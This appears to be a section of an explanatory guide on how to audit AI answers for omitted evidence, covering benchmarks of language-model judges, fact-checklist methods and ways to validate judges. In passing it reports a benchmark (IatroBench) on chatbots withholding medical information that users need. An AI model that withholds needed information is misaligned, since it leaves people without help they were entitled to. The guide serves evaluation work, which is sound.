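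Language models can miss omissions even when they have the complete text. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models in *AbsenceBench*. They gave each model a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, along with a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The best model had an average F1 score of 71%. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead, three models found them almost perfectly in poems and scored at least 86% on code. Those three models scored 56.9% lower on average when they had to find missing lines.

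These models probably miss omissions because they work by weighing the pieces of text they are given, and a gap is not one of those pieces. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, but an auditor can't do this without already knowing where the gaps are. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better at comparing two copies, but later studies found a similar weakness in language models used as judges.

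### Asking a judge whether anything is missing

The most detailed of these studies concerns software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The error was a missing fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

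The researchers tried eight versions of a judge that read the transcript and the note. They varied whether it checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is chance. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

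Even these figures overstate how well the judge would do in a real audit, where there is no correct version of the note to compare with. When the judge saw one note at a time, the version that did best on the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

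Rewording the instructions helped little. Fox and colleagues tested a judge already in commercial use that had been instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. They also used software that rewrites prompts and keeps the highest-scoring versions, but its improvements disappeared on new notes. Letting the judge reason at length raised one version's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered facts also rose.

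*Time to REFLECT* tests judges on the work of research agents, which is closer to what a source audit examines. It has 472 pairs, each with an agent's work and a copy containing one planted fault, and the judge must score the original higher. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of pairs with reasoning faults, 54.5% with faults in the use of search tools and 47.5% with faults in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so these percentages can't be compared directly with a coin flip or with the scores on clinical notes. Judging one step or passage at a time raised the best result to 56.9%.

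The benchmark calls two different faults "evidence omission". In 36 pairs, the agent finds relevant evidence but leaves it out, which is the fault that matters for selective quotation. These pairs belong to a category that also includes fabricated evidence, and the best judge was right on 38% of that category. In another 28 pairs, the report makes a claim without enough support, which an ordinary citation check might catch.

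### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning the question about absence into many questions about presence. Their most thorough method has four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and marks whether it is there.
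4. Software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

A cheaper method is to ask the model in a single prompt to list the facts and then check each one, allowing it to reason at length. The table shows the majority verdict from three runs of that prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
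| Checklist of about 25 items, written by a model | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Graded list of facts, checked one by one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note but returns only a score. The longer method identifies the missing fact, which a person can check in seconds.

Giving the judge a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its result on the paired test only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Grading the facts by importance also matters. A simpler method that checked about 62 ungraded facts flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no sensible note includes everything said in a consultation.

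Averaging the verdicts loses most of their value for detecting omissions. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

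A model judge's overall label can contradict its verdicts on individual items. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether chatbots withhold medical information that a user needs. Each question had a checklist of six to eight critical actions that a good answer should cover. Claude Opus 4.6 marked each action as covered, partly covered or missed, then chose a label for the whole answer. It labelled 329 answers as covering every critical action, but it had marked at least one action as missed in 98 of them. It is safer to have software compute the overall label from the individual verdicts.

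Checking facts one by one can miss omissions. In 57 notes, a fact was missing from the part where it belonged but was mentioned in passing elsewhere. This method flagged none of those notes, while the single prompt flagged 4. It was also poor at noticing added or altered facts, so it needs a separate accuracy check.

Performance changed a lot on real notes. In a test on 261 notes from commercial products, the longer method flagged 22.4% of the notes that an earlier review had cleared, and the single prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the earlier review could have missed omissions. The researchers sell evaluation tools, but they have published their prompts and most of their data.

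### Checking an answer against labelled sources

An auditor who has built a candidate pool does not need a model to decide what to look for, because the pool is already a list and people have confirmed its position labels. The method could then work as follows.

1. Before anyone reads the answer, grade how much each source matters to the reader.
2. Write each source's main finding as one sentence, such as "A trial of 1,200 adults found no benefit."
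3. Give the judge the answer and one finding at a time. Ask whether the answer reports that finding, and require a quotation as proof.
4. Have software confirm that the quotation appears in the answer.
5. Flag the answer if a critical contrary finding is absent.

Here is how the verdicts might look for an answer about the supplement that cites some contrary trials:

| Contrary trial | Importance | What the answer contains | Verdict |
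|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 adults | Critical | Nothing | Missing |
| 900 adults | Critical | A citation for how it measured symptoms | Cited, but finding missing |
| 500 adults | Useful | "A 2022 trial found no benefit" | Reported |
| 300 adults | Useful | "Results have been mixed" | Too vague to count |
| 100 adults | Minor | Nothing | Missing |

The answer cites two of the five contrary trials and alludes to a third, but omits the findings of the two largest. Software that only matched citations would have counted the trial of 900 adults as included. The judge also has to accept statements that cover several trials at once, such as "Five other trials of similar quality found no benefit".

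The judge should check the supporting sources in the same way, without knowing which sources support the conclusion. If the answer also leaves out large favourable trials, it may be incomplete rather than selective.

Passing mentions need special care, given the results on clinical notes. An answer might open with a firm yes and mention a large contrary trial only in its ninth paragraph. A judge that searches the whole answer will find the trial and mark it as reported. Running the check again on only the opening summary and the conclusion would show whether the finding appears in the parts most people read.

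No published study seems to have tested this procedure on contested evidence, so its accuracy is unknown. The task could be easier than checking clinical notes, because the list is shorter and people have already reviewed it. It could also be harder, because sources can disagree with each other, unlike a single transcript, and an answer can mention a contrary trial but dismiss it unfairly. The detection rates for clinical notes are a good reason to try the procedure, but they don't show how well it will work on contested evidence.

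Asking a model to list contrary sources from memory would be a poor substitute for a search. Chen and colleagues found that models were much better at judging whether an item belonged on a list than at writing the whole list. Combining ten attempts by the same model recovered at most 55% of the correct items. The newer GPT-5.1 wrote nearly complete lists when it could reason first and a simple rule defined what belonged, but no simple rule generates the names of all the trials that found no benefit.

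### Comparing news reports of the same event

*On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) applies a similar idea to news, with other outlets' reports as the pool. It uses articles from 41 outlets with different political leanings, grouped by event. The method splits all the articles about an event into sentences, and a model decides which are important, using another outlet's article as context. Software then checks whether each article contains a sentence similar in meaning to each important one. An outlet's cherry-picking score is the number of important statements it leaves out, averaged over many events.

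The best model had an F1 score of about 89% for recognising important statements, which is a different task from detecting omissions. About two-thirds of the statements in the dataset were important, so even a model that called every statement important would score nearly 80%.

The method counts every important omission, whichever side it would have helped, so it would need position labels to tell cherry-picking from plain incompleteness.

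An auditor without time to build a full pool could borrow this approach by asking several AI systems the same question and comparing their answers. If three answers mention a large contrary trial and the fourth does not, the trial is worth looking up. This would miss anything that all the systems left out, which could easily happen if they use similar search engines.

### Changing a fact in the source

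In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) change one fact in the source and measure whether an existing summary becomes less likely, rather than asking a judge. For example, they change "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" to "nearly two thirds". A language model should then assign a lower probability to a summary that mentions three quarters, because it no longer fits the source, while the change should have less effect on a summary that never mentioned the figure.

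$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

Here *S* is the summary, *X* is the original source and *X′* is the altered one. The average log probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the summary is *ℓ*. A small Δ suggests that the summary omitted the fact. The model that calculates the probabilities doesn't have to be the one that wrote the summary, so an auditor could use an open model to examine a commercial system's answer.

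The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a particular fact. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it. Chance is 0.5. Averaging over up to three replacements for each fact gave AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 across four models, compared with 0.64 for the best method that used only the text. Using replacements meant for other facts lowered the AUROC almost to chance, so the method responds to the particular fact.

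The method also responds to wording. When the researchers rephrased the fact without changing its meaning, the summary's probability still shifted, probably in part because summaries reuse words from their sources. Subtracting that shift reduced the scores to between 0.59 and 0.62, compared most fairly with 0.71 to 0.78 for a single replacement. After the adjustment, the method was no better than the best text-only method.

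The method would also have difficulty with contested evidence. If an auditor changes a contrary trial's result from no benefit to a clear benefit, the sources as a whole favour the supplement more, so an answer that says yes could become more probable even if it never mentioned that trial. For now, the method is better suited to checking for a specific number or condition than to deciding whether an answer represents the evidence fairly.

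### Validating a judge

Before relying on a judge, an auditor can test it on answers with **planted omissions**. The auditor starts with answers that two people agree report every critical contrary finding, removes one finding from each, and keeps the original for comparison. Removing a fact cleanly is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

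The test should also include partial omissions, such as an answer that cites a trial but leaves out its result. Removing supporting findings from some answers shows whether the judge detects these omissions as reliably as omissions of opposing findings.

Chen and colleagues show why tests of omission detection need **clean controls**, which are complete answers. They gave GPT-5.1 lists of words that were supposed to follow a simple rule, along with all 15 candidate words, and asked it to correct any mistakes. It caught 63.6% of planted omissions but also proposed additions to 54.4% of the lists that were already complete, and the nine-point difference could be due to chance. For wrongly included words, the corresponding difference was 30 points. On lists of synonyms, it proposed additions to complete lists more often than it caught omissions.

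**Human review** tests whether people agree with the model judge, but they may agree because both follow the same flawed instructions. Gringras had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same medical answers for harmful omissions, using different instructions. Opus found some harm in 551 answers, and Gemini gave 477 of those a score of zero. When two physicians used Gemini's instructions, Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Those instructions limited the penalty for an answer that refused to help but referred the user to someone who could. Before seeing the scoring instructions, some reviewers should therefore say in their own words what a reader needed to know.

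People also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, roughly the same as for other errors. Reviewers should have the list of contrary findings as they read, and they should check some answers that the judge passed.

Using judges from different model families can reveal results that depend on one model. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight tests with a Gemini model. It was again much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts, but one version caught about 20% of notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate below 4%, which none of the original eight tests had done. The Gemini model also had more room to reason, so the model family may not be the only cause of the difference. Agreement between two judges is still weak evidence, because both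 can miss the same things, as the models that screened papers for systematic reviews seemed to.

The auditor should choose the judge's instructions and cutoffs on one set of questions and test them on another. In the experiments with automatic rewriting, one prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. The final test should use real answers from the system under audit, because the false-alarm rates measured on constructed clinical notes did not hold for real ones.

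Once the auditor knows a judge's detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, even a weak judge can help estimate how common omissions are. If it flags a share *r* of the answers, the true share with an omission is roughly:

$$p \approx \frac{r - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 24.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7% flags 80 of 1,000 answers. The formula gives an omission rate of about 24%, or 242 answers. About 60 of the 80 flags would be correct, and the judge would have missed about 180 answers with an omission.

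This estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues' method wrongly flagged three of 112 complete notes, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.6%. The estimated share of answers with an omission is 30% at the low end of that range and 2% at the high end. Testing 1,000 complete notes and finding the same false-alarm rate would narrow the estimated share to roughly 20% to 27%.
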